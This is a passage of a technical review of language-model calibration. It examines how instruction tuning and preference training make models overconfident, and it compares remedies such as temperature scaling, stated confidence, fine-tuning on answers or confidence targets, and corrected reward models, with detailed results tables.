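The target confidence is the product of two factors. The first is the base model's total probability on the two answers. The second is the relative support for the assistant's answer in the assistant's later layers, after the point where the two models' predictions diverge. If the base model puts 80% on the two answers together and the relative support for the assistant's answer is 60%, the target confidence is 48%. On MMLU, this method reduced the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.138 to 0.007 without changing any answers.

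Results for an earlier version of the method, Dual-Align, were less consistent. On MMLU, it reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B, while ordinary temperature scaling with labelled questions reached 0.015. For Qwen2.5 32B, Dual-Align lowered ECE only from 0.113 to 0.092. The DiCal paper also proposes a measure that shows when errors on questions where the models agree cancel out errors on questions where they disagree.

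*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and takes the confidence from the base model itself. The assistant writes the answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's words. This may work well in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the information survives post-training, since the base model never went through post-training. All these methods also depend on the base model being well calibrated on the task, which He and colleagues caution isn't always true.

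### Asking the model for its confidence

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested the other remedy, which is to read the confidence from what the assistant states. It compared five assistants on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Several did not expose their probabilities, so the researchers measured output frequency directly by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. To get stated confidence, one prompt asked the model for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE of both methods.

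| Model | TriviaQA, frequency | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, frequency | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, frequency | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

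Stated confidence had a lower ECE in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by more than half. Much of the improvement came from asking the model for alternative answers. With a single guess, GPT-3.5's stated confidence on SciQ had an ECE of 0.234, barely better than its answer frequency. Tian and colleagues liken the effect of alternatives to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider the opposite. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not help.

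Llama 2's results are mixed on measures other than ECE. On TriviaQA, its Brier score after temperature scaling was worse with stated confidence (0.182 against 0.156). Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is when it answers only its most confident questions, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On this measure, where higher is better, stated confidence was worse on TriviaQA (0.816 against 0.865) and SciQ (0.648 against 0.707), and better only on TruthfulQA (0.465 against 0.407). Llama 2's stated percentages were closer to its average accuracy but often less useful for identifying errors. Even GPT-4 gained little on this measure outside TruthfulQA.

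The same paper contains evidence that something is lost. RLHF generally worsened both ECE and the selective-accuracy measure for the answer probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Rescaling couldn't restore a lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the selective-accuracy measure also depends on overall accuracy, so a worse score isn't clear evidence of that loss.

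Later work is less favourable to stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in 2026 that it too gets worse after instruction tuning. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but see this as a limit of current models that better training could remove. Others correct the percentages after the model gives them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* has the model write alternative answers and state its confidence in each answer separately, then divides each figure by the total. A model that gives 90% to one answer and 60% to a rival would end up with 60% and 40%.

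### Where the corrections break down

A temperature that suits one kind of question may not suit another. He and colleagues found that a fixed temperature of 2.5 was a strong baseline across their tasks, but the best temperature could differ vastly from task to task. In Mariya's study, the fitted temperature for Qwen was 8.7 on the English questions and 10.9 on the Arabic ones. Both values were fitted on questions of the same kind as the test questions, so the low ECEs don't show how well the correction would work on other kinds.

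Even within one exam, a correction that is right on average can be wrong for a particular speciality. Mariya also used the rescaled probabilities to build lists of options intended to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The lists met that target overall, but for Qwen they contained the right answer for only 81% of the 74 English microbiology questions and 78% of the 128 Arabic surgery questions. These groups are small, and Mariya treats the figures as exploratory.

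Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a different temperature for every token because they argue that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. The gain supports their premise that a single temperature is too crude, though a more flexible correction can also go wrong in more ways on unfamiliar questions.

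Users of closed models often can't apply these methods because they see neither the probabilities nor the base model. They can ask the same question repeatedly, as Tian and colleagues did, but this is expensive and gives only a coarse estimate. If all ten replies agree, the estimate is 100% for that answer and zero for every other, and no finite temperature changes it. This may partly explain why, on TruthfulQA, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-4's answer frequencies only from 0.445 to 0.334, but reduced the ECE of its stated confidence in a single guess from 0.350 to 0.156.

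Correcting the probabilities also does not change the wording that users read. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a related remedy, raising the models' sampling temperature. Even at the maximum setting, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt.

The choice between answer probability and stated confidence can also depend on how researchers set up the comparison. Kim and Kang kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgement of whether it was right the same, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured the answer's probability. That text was either the question alone or the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. They tested five assistants on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 comparisons.

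After the bare question, the average answer probability was 15%, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 cases. After the original prompt, it was 73%, and above accuracy in all 20. Switching between the two changed whether stated confidence or answer probability had the lower ECE in 8 cases. It also changed which had the higher AUROC in 8 cases, counting only changes too large to put down to chance. On average, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, while answer probability had 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. A change of scale can't explain this difference, because the order of the answers changed too.

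The AUROC of 0.76 supports the idea that answer probabilities retain useful information after post-training. It also weakens the case for relying on stated confidence, which did worse in that setting. Kim and Kang recommend reading the probability in the prompt that produced the answer when deciding whether to show that answer to a user. They also found that a correction fitted with one prompt did not carry over to the other, so a developer who changes the prompt would have to refit it. The effect was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options, and the same signal always had the higher AUROC. This suggests that the multiple-choice tests behind most of the temperature-scaling results do not capture a difficulty that users face with open questions.

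## The case that fine-tuning can improve calibration

The corrections in the previous section don't change the assistant's parameters. Other researchers retrain the assistant, reasoning that if one round of training damaged its calibration, another can repair it. Some train it on a field's questions and their correct answers, hoping that its calibration also improves. Others train its confidence directly by showing it how sure it should have been. Both methods have worked in experiments, but only training on correct answers resembles how developers usually train specialist models.

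### Training on correct answers

Fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice questions lowers −log π(y | x), where x is the question and y is the letter of the right option. This loss penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right. If it always gives 99% to its choice and splits the rest evenly, its average loss is 1.72. If it gives 70% to its choice and 10% to each of the other options, its average loss is 0.94. Training can therefore lower the loss by reducing confidence, even if the model learns nothing about the subject.

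*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) generalizes this argument. It considers how much a simple adjustment of the probabilities could still lower the loss, and proves that this amount bounds a smoothed measure of calibration error from above and below. If temperature scaling lowers an assistant's loss, further training could also lower it. However, the argument applies to the loss on new questions, and training can keep lowering the loss on the training questions after the loss on new ones has stopped falling.

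Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They blame the models' overconfidence on "preference collapse", in which preference training pushes nearly all the probability onto one option. Three had gone through DPO. The researchers describe the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model, although their summary of its training mentions only fine-tuning on user-shared conversations.

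They trained each model on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), computing the loss only on the answer letter. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, school science questions that they had not used in training. For comparison, they applied temperature scaling to the original models, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on held-out questions. The table shows the ECE of the models' chosen answers.

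| Model | Training fields, original | Training fields, temperature scaling | Training fields, fine-tuned | ARC, original | ARC, temperature scaling | ARC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

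On the training fields, fine-tuning reduced ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points, far less than ECE fell, so most of the improvement probably came from lower confidence. The cause is less clear for Vicuna on ARC, where accuracy rose by 9 points and ECE fell by 5, so the accuracy gain alone could explain the lower ECE.

The models also remained about as good at conversation. When GPT-4 compared replies from the fine-tuned and original versions, it preferred the fine-tuned version's 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. But the researchers measured calibration only on option letters, so the results don't show whether calibration improved for longer replies.

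Xiao and colleagues picked these four models partly because they were badly calibrated. The official Llama 3.1 8B assistant was reasonably calibrated in their tests, so they used the Tulu version instead. A developer should therefore not expect the same size of improvement from an average assistant. ARC is also an easy test of transfer, because the models had already been trained on school science questions from OpenBookQA.

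It is also unclear how much the subject matter contributed to the improvement in calibration. The main text attributes the improvement to domain knowledge, but the appendix says that training on the answer letter alone reduces overconfidence by teaching the model "patterns rather than knowledge". Accuracy rose only slightly, which fits the appendix's explanation better. If that explanation is right, the models may have learned how often they are wrong on exam questions, which is useful but has little to do with medicine or science.

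### How it compares with temperature scaling

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on all four models in the training fields, but on ARC each method did better on two models, and the two were almost tied on Llama. Xiao and colleagues also report class-wise ECE, which checks each option letter separately. For example, when the model gives B a probability of 30%, B should be right 30% of the time. On this measure, temperature scaling did better on all four models in the training fields, scoring 0.034 to 0.049 against 0.058 to 0.080 for fine-tuning. Across both measures and both tests, fine-tuning did better in nine comparisons and temperature scaling in seven.

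Some of these results depend on the number of bins, which is ten in the table. With 14 bins, Olmo's ECE on ARC was 0.057 after fine-tuning and 0.027 after temperature scaling, which reverses their order in the table. The original Olmo model's ECE also fell from 0.133 to 0.091, a surprisingly large shift for a change of bins alone. Xiao and colleagues regard the two sets of results as consistent because fine-tuning still had the lower ECE in five of eight comparisons. The evidence that fine-tuning corrects overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that it does so better than temperature scaling, which fits only one number.

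### A more accurate variant

In a second variant, the researchers trained the models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers, and added a penalty for calibration error. Accuracy in the training fields rose by 17 to 23 points over the original models, to as much as 85%. ECE was between 0.047 and 0.099, lower than in the original models but higher than after training on the answer letter alone.

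The large gain in accuracy barely carried over to ARC, where this variant did about as well as the simpler one. What the models learned was specific to the sources of the training questions, though test questions that nearly duplicate training questions could produce the same pattern.

The gain in accuracy also makes this variant's ECE look better than it should. Llama's accuracy rose by 21 points but its ECE fell by only 11, so its average confidence must have increased.

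The penalty itself did little good at the weight the researchers chose. Adding it left ECE about the same in three of the four models and lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. In the fourth, Vicuna, it reduced ECE from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. When the models were trained with only the penalty and not on answers, ECE was close to zero, but they got only about a quarter of the questions right, no better than guessing.

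### The "calibratable" and "non-calibratable" regimes

Xiao and colleagues offer a theory to explain why the more accurate variant has a higher ECE. They define a* as the accuracy of the most accurate model with zero ECE. A model whose accuracy a is no higher than a* is in the "calibratable" regime and can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. Above a* is the "non-calibratable" regime, where ECE must be greater than zero. In their illustration a* is 60%, so a model that gets 70% right cannot be perfectly calibrated. They also derive an upper limit on ECE of 2|a − a*|, but acknowledge that a badly trained model can exceed it.

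By the definition of a*, no model more accurate than a* can have zero ECE, because its own accuracy would then set a*. The theory is informative about real models only if some of them are more accurate than a*, and a simple construction gives reason to doubt that any are.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 800 answers at 97% confidence, of which 720 are right, and 200 at 70%, of which 110 are right. Its accuracy is 83% and its ECE is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.086, close to the results for the more accurate Llama variant. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed in its group, so that 97% becomes 90% and 70% becomes 55%, reduces ECE to zero without changing any answers. Accuracy is still 83%, so a* must be at least 83%. The same step works at any level of accuracy, so no model's accuracy can be above a*.

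The construction also works for the full set of option probabilities, by grouping questions by the model's chosen letter and its confidence, then setting each option's probability to the share of the group's questions on which that option is correct. This makes class-wise ECE zero too. Accuracy never falls, because the model's choice changes only when another option is correct more often in that group.

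Xiao and colleagues use a similar step to set the targets for their calibration penalty. They replace the confidence in the chosen answer with the accuracy of its bin, and adjust the other probabilities so that the options stay in the same order. Their theorems also assume a model that can represent any distribution over answers. Such a model could give 100% to the right option every time, with perfect accuracy and zero ECE, so a* would be 100%.

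A particular network trained with a particular loss may not reach high accuracy and calibrated probabilities at the same time, as the experiments with the penalty illustrate. This is a limit on training rather than on calibration in general, because someone who can adjust the model's confidence afterwards doesn't face the trade-off. Xiao and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the original models, so their results don't show how much of the accurate variant's calibration error it would have removed.

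The construction is called histogram binning. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proves that it is approximately calibrated on new data, even when the same examples determine both the bins and their accuracies. According to *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), scaling methods with a few fitted parameters cannot offer a comparable guarantee without assumptions about the data.

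However, binning can change the order of the confidences, because a bin with higher confidence may have lower accuracy (*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, 2023). It also removes any differences in confidence between answers in the same bin. Like temperature scaling, it needs fresh, representative examples with known answers (*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, 2021).

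### Training on confidence itself

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence more accurately. They asked the model each training question ten times and recorded the most common answer and how many of the ten replies gave it. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were right. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, answers given in eight of ten replies might be right only 35% of the time. The model would then learn to give its most common answer with a confidence of about 35%. They added random noise of up to five percentage points in either direction to these confidence values so that the model would use a wider range of them.

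The researchers trained the model on its own most common answer, whether right or wrong, so its accuracy was unlikely to change much. The answer key affected only the confidence. The table shows the results for stated confidence. For the first three tests, the researchers trained the model on other questions from the same dataset. For the last three, they trained it on those three datasets together and tested it on new fields: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), clinical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal reasoning (LegalBench).

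| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 21% | 21% |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 49% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 81% | 78% |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 69% | 68% |
| LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 58% | 62% |

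The rise in AUROC matters as much as the fall in ECE. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, cautions that a method that works at only one level of accuracy may have learned the dataset's average accuracy. A model that had learned only that average would have an AUROC near 0.5. In all six tests, GPT-4.1-mini got better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

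The large improvements on the first three tests are partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten replies agreed, which made the tests harder. The model's most common answer was right 54% of the time on the full MMLU-Pro set, but only 31% on the test set. If its average stated confidence had been the same on both, its ECE before training would have been roughly 0.37 on the full set, instead of 0.61.

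The harder training questions may also explain why calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. A model that has learned to give low confidence on hard questions may give confidence that is too low on a test where it gets about 80% right. Calibration on TruthfulQA also got worse when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, whose ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.18. Llama's ECE improved more than GPT-4.1-mini's on the medical test (from 0.27 to 0.09) and the legal test (from 0.34 to 0.08).

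Training on several fields also seems safer than training on one. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on trivia alone, its ECE on the mathematics problems fell from 0.75 to 0.38, but its accuracy fell from 21% to 6%.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested what the answer key contributed, by training the model to report the raw level of agreement among its repeated samples instead. AUROC hardly changed, but ECE on the first three tests was between 0.23 and 0.37, compared with between 0.04 and 0.08 when the answer key was used. Repeated sampling was enough to teach the model which answers were more likely to be correct, but it needed known answers to learn how likely they were.

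The researchers also had the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on these choices did not improve its percentages, or vice versa, which suggests that fine-tuning on one format does not give the model a general ability to judge its own reliability. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks reduced ECE to 0.15 on both the medical and the legal test.

Other methods use different training signals. The loss in *ConfTuner* depends only on whether each answer was right, so the method needs no target percentages. After training on one set of multi-step questions, average ECE over that set and four unseen ones fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) takes its targets from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal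 activations. Researchers can also reward calibrated confidence during reinforcement learning.

All these methods need examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) reports an attempt with Gemma 3 4B that failed because a filter had left almost only high confidence targets in the training data. Removing the filter helped the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, but the model then stated only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that calibration was worse when models learned confidence only from correct responses than when they also learned it from incorrect ones.

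### Ordinary domain fine-tuning

These experiments show that supervised training can improve calibration when researchers design it for that purpose or select it by measuring ECE, but not that the usual training on medical or legal texts does so. Such training is meant to make the model more accurate or useful in its field. Its loss may affect answer probabilities, as in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, but contains no term for the model's stated confidence. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) likewise distinguishes adapting a model to a task from making its confidence reliable, and notes that fine-tuned models can remain overconfident.

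Even training on correct answers can make calibration worse if it goes on too long. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3 8B rose from 93.0% early in fine-tuning to 93.4% later, while its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested ordinary fine-tuning on translation, question answering and mathematics, with six models and 12 confidence measures. Confidence scores became worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104, and the original model's results did not predict which would happen. The study did not measure ECE, but its results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on a task generally makes confidence scores more reliable.

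Fine-tuning can help a model recognise uncertainty when that is an explicit goal of the training. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a set of models fine-tuned partly to recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain. On hospital records, they did this with 59% to 66% accuracy. None of the off-the-shelf models exceeded 6%, including the medical models BioLLaMA and Med42. These figures don't show whether the models' confidence percentages are calibrated.

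Developers of specialist models also seldom check calibration. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of language models adapted for clinical use. They judged 25 to be at high risk of bias, partly because of inadequate calibration assessment. Only seven of the 35 relied mainly on fine-tuning, and many of the others gave the model documents to consult instead. Across health care more widely, a review by Bedi and colleagues, cited in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, found that 1.2% of 519 studies of language models measured calibration.

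## How instruction tuning and preference training make models overconfident

Supervised fine-tuning can repair an assistant's calibration, but it and preference training are also the two main suspected causes of the original miscalibration. Comparing what each stage's loss rewards, and measuring the same model's calibration after each stage, helps separate their effects.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

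Pretraining minimises log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so a model that is systematically overconfident or underconfident could lower its loss by correcting the error.

Suppose a base model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on each of a group of questions, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. Its expected log loss on whether the leading answer is right is −(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3) = 0.696. If the model lowered each 70% to 60% and divided the remaining 10 percentage points among the other answers in proportion to their probabilities, the loss would fall to 0.673.

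*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* turns this into a theorem about confidence in an answer's meaning, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no rule that adjusts the probability of its leading answer based only on its confidence in that answer would lower its loss on those questions.

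The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds any correction that is easy to learn. To make "Paris" less likely in all its phrasings, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so this correction is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris". A model can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city, but not for a long calculation.

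The theory therefore predicts that step-by-step reasoning can disrupt calibration even in a base model, and the experiments support this. On mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common of a model's 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but its lead over the others was often small. Confidence is the share of samples that agree, so an answer given in 30 of the 50 samples has a confidence of 60%, even if such answers are nearly always right. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a set made up mainly of competition problems.

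The researchers also tested the proposed cause by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model size and answer style, calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well. This is a correlation, and most of the badly calibrated cases involved step-by-step reasoning, which may also disrupt calibration in other ways.

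Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so the theory extends to it, but only for questions like those in the training data and only while the loss on new data is not rising. The paper notes that language model developers usually stop pretraining before that loss rises, while image classifier developers often continue because they care more about the error rate. Instruction tuning may meet neither condition, because it often involves several passes over a small set of examples that look nothing like exam questions.

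RLHF and DPO do not minimise a proper loss on answers, so the theory gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated after either one, though it doesn't rule out calibration. This fits the paper's Mistral 7B comparison, in which the DPO version was the badly calibrated one.

### What preference training aims for

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model π₀. For a given prompt, define

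π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. The ideal trained model therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β). For two answers A and B,

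odds after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

The reward difference comes from the raters' preferences. In the usual reward model, the share of raters who prefer A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), so if 70% prefer A, the difference is log(70/30), or about 0.847. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.847/0.1), or about 4,800. If the two answers were equally likely before training, A becomes about 4,800 times as likely as B, even though 30% of raters preferred B.

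The table gives the final probability of A, relative to B, when the two start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They note that split votes are common, since trained labellers in two earlier projects disagreed 23% and 37% of the time. Their main concern is that, even at β = 1, the trained model matches the raters only if the starting model gives both answers equal probability. If the starting model gives B 90% and A 10%, and 70% of raters prefer A, the trained model gives A only 21%. Neither a perfect reward model nor a different measure of drift would remove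 this bias.

Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which rewards variety. In theory, the answers then appear in the proportions that raters prefer. But applying the bonus to every possible string made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce nonsense, so they used it only for answers that are plausible under the starting model and kept the drift penalty for the rest. For Llama 2 7B, this reduced the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, so much of the mismatch remained.

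### Why real training stops short

Real training doesn't reach odds of 4,800 to 1 on every such pair. Developers stop after a limited number of updates, partly to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. All prompts also share the same parameters, so training cannot set the odds for each pair separately. Stopping early leaves the model between its starting probabilities and the optimum. Xiao and colleagues (2024) consider early stopping only a partial remedy, because the optimum is still biased.

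DPO derives from the same formula, but it can add to the overconfidence when its data contain only one vote per pair. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where m is β times the difference between the preferred answer's gain in log-probability and the rejected answer's. If seven of ten votes on a pair favor A over B, the average loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.7, with m computed for A as the preferred answer, and m stops growing there. With only one vote, the loss keeps falling as m grows, even if a larger vote would have been close.

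Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that this unlimited growth produces confident errors. They tested a version of DPO that caps m, so that widening the gap beyond the cap brings no further benefit in training. The cap is lower when the starting model is uncertain. They trained an already post-trained Mistral 7B for ten passes over the preference data, with and without the cap, and tested it on 22,267 trivia and factual questions.

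| Measure | Standard DPO, 1 pass | Standard DPO, 10 passes | Capped DPO, 1 pass | Capped DPO, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 42.9% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| ECE | 0.282 | 0.410 | 0.279 | 0.363 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 95% or more | 1,630 | 2,137 | 1,591 | 1,480 |

The cap reduced the number of very confident errors after long training, but it had less effect on average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence rose from about 76% to 84% in both versions, so the capped model's lower ECE after ten passes came from its higher accuracy.

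The cap also made little difference after a single pass. The model made 1,615 very confident errors before this training and 1,630 after one pass of standard DPO. Unlimited growth of the gap can cause harm in long runs, but it explains little of the overconfidence here, which was already there.

The paper's numbers may be unreliable because two of its tables conflict. The main table lists 52.3% accuracy for the base version of Mistral 7B on the combined questions, but another table lists 28.5% and 45.1% on the two sets that make them up, which cannot average to 52.3%.

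### From preferences to facts

The formula for the RLHF optimum gives the probabilities of competing answers to the prompts used in training. It doesn't determine how a model will spread probability over A, B, C and D on an unseen exam, so experiments are needed to find out whether preference collapse spreads to factual questions.

In their 2025 paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies will do the same with exam options, whether or not its choice is right. Preference-trained models are overconfident on such questions, but other causes could explain this. A stronger test would measure both effects in the same models and check whether those that concentrate more probability on one reply are also more overconfident on exams.

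The 2024 paper gives a reason to doubt that the two effects are closely related. When the researchers compared pairs of replies, they found that even before preference training, the model often gave one reply nearly all the probability. They suggest that length may be responsible, since a reply's probability shrinks with every token. Option letters are all equally short, so length would not cause the same imbalance between them.

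### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Preference training could also raise confidence more directly, by rewarding answers that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor such answers. They used pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that marks one answer in each pair as better. To each answer they added a line stating a random confidence score out of 10, from either a high range (7 to 10) or a low range (0 to 3). The reward model then scored the same answer with high and with low confidence.

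ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, gave the high-confidence version the higher score for 2,884 of the better answers and the low-confidence version for only 89. It also scored the high-confidence version higher for most of the worse answers, by 2,598 to 374, although low confidence should score higher there. When the researchers gave the better answer low confidence and the worse answer high confidence, ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in only 41% of pairs, compared with 92% when neither answer stated a confidence.

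The bias was weaker in Tulu 2 7B, a model trained with DPO. The researchers used it as an implicit reward model, scoring each answer by how much DPO had changed its probability. High confidence received the higher score for about 60% of the better answers and 59% of the worse ones.

A "worse" answer in this dataset is not necessarily wrong. Numerical confidence ratings are also rare in reward models' training data, so "Confidence: 2" may lower the score partly because it is unusual. The test still shows that a model could get a higher reward from ArmoRM by stating high confidence, regardless of the quality of its answer.

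### How much confidence this adds

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with RLHF, starting from supervised fine-tuned versions. They tested the models' stated confidence on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the ECE of Llama 3 8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. "Professional knowledge" covers four professional subjects from MMLU.

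| Test | Supervised fine-tuning only | Standard RLHF | RLHF with confidence prompts | Corrected reward model | Corrected reward calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
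| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

This model's ECE fell after standard RLHF in nine of the twelve comparisons, although the paper describes standard RLHF as making calibration worse. ECE fell because accuracy usually rose by more than confidence did. Estimated again as accuracy plus ECE, the model's average stated confidence was already 86% to 99% after supervised fine-tuning, depending on the test, and RLHF raised it by at most 2.3 points. For Mistral 7B answering directly, ECE rose on five of the six tests, but always by less than 0.02. Most of these models' stated overconfidence was therefore present before preference training began.

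The training prompts in standard RLHF didn't ask for confidence, so the reward model seldom scored responses that stated it. In another run, the researchers added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. For Llama 3 8B, ECE was higher than after standard RLHF in nine of the twelve comparisons. With direct answers, AUROC was exactly 0.50 on GSM8K and object counting, as it would be if the model stated the same confidence every time. These results are the study's best evidence that the reward model's bias can pass to the language model.

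### Two corrections to the reward

The first correction retrains the reward model to value high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, its loss is

−log σ(r(y⁺, high) − r(y⁺, low)) − log σ(r(y⁻, low) − r(y⁻, high)).

The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during RLHF. The training program removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a score r for what remains, and compares it with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

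r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5).

If an answer scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point to its reward and zero confidence takes one away; if it scores one point below, the effect is reversed. The first correction uses existing preference data that mark one answer in each pair as better, and the second uses the reward model's score, so neither requires labels for which answers are right.

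Both methods produced lower ECE than standard RLHF on all six tests in the table. Accuracy and scores on two tests of general conversation and problem-solving stayed similar. A version of the first method adapted for DPO also lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

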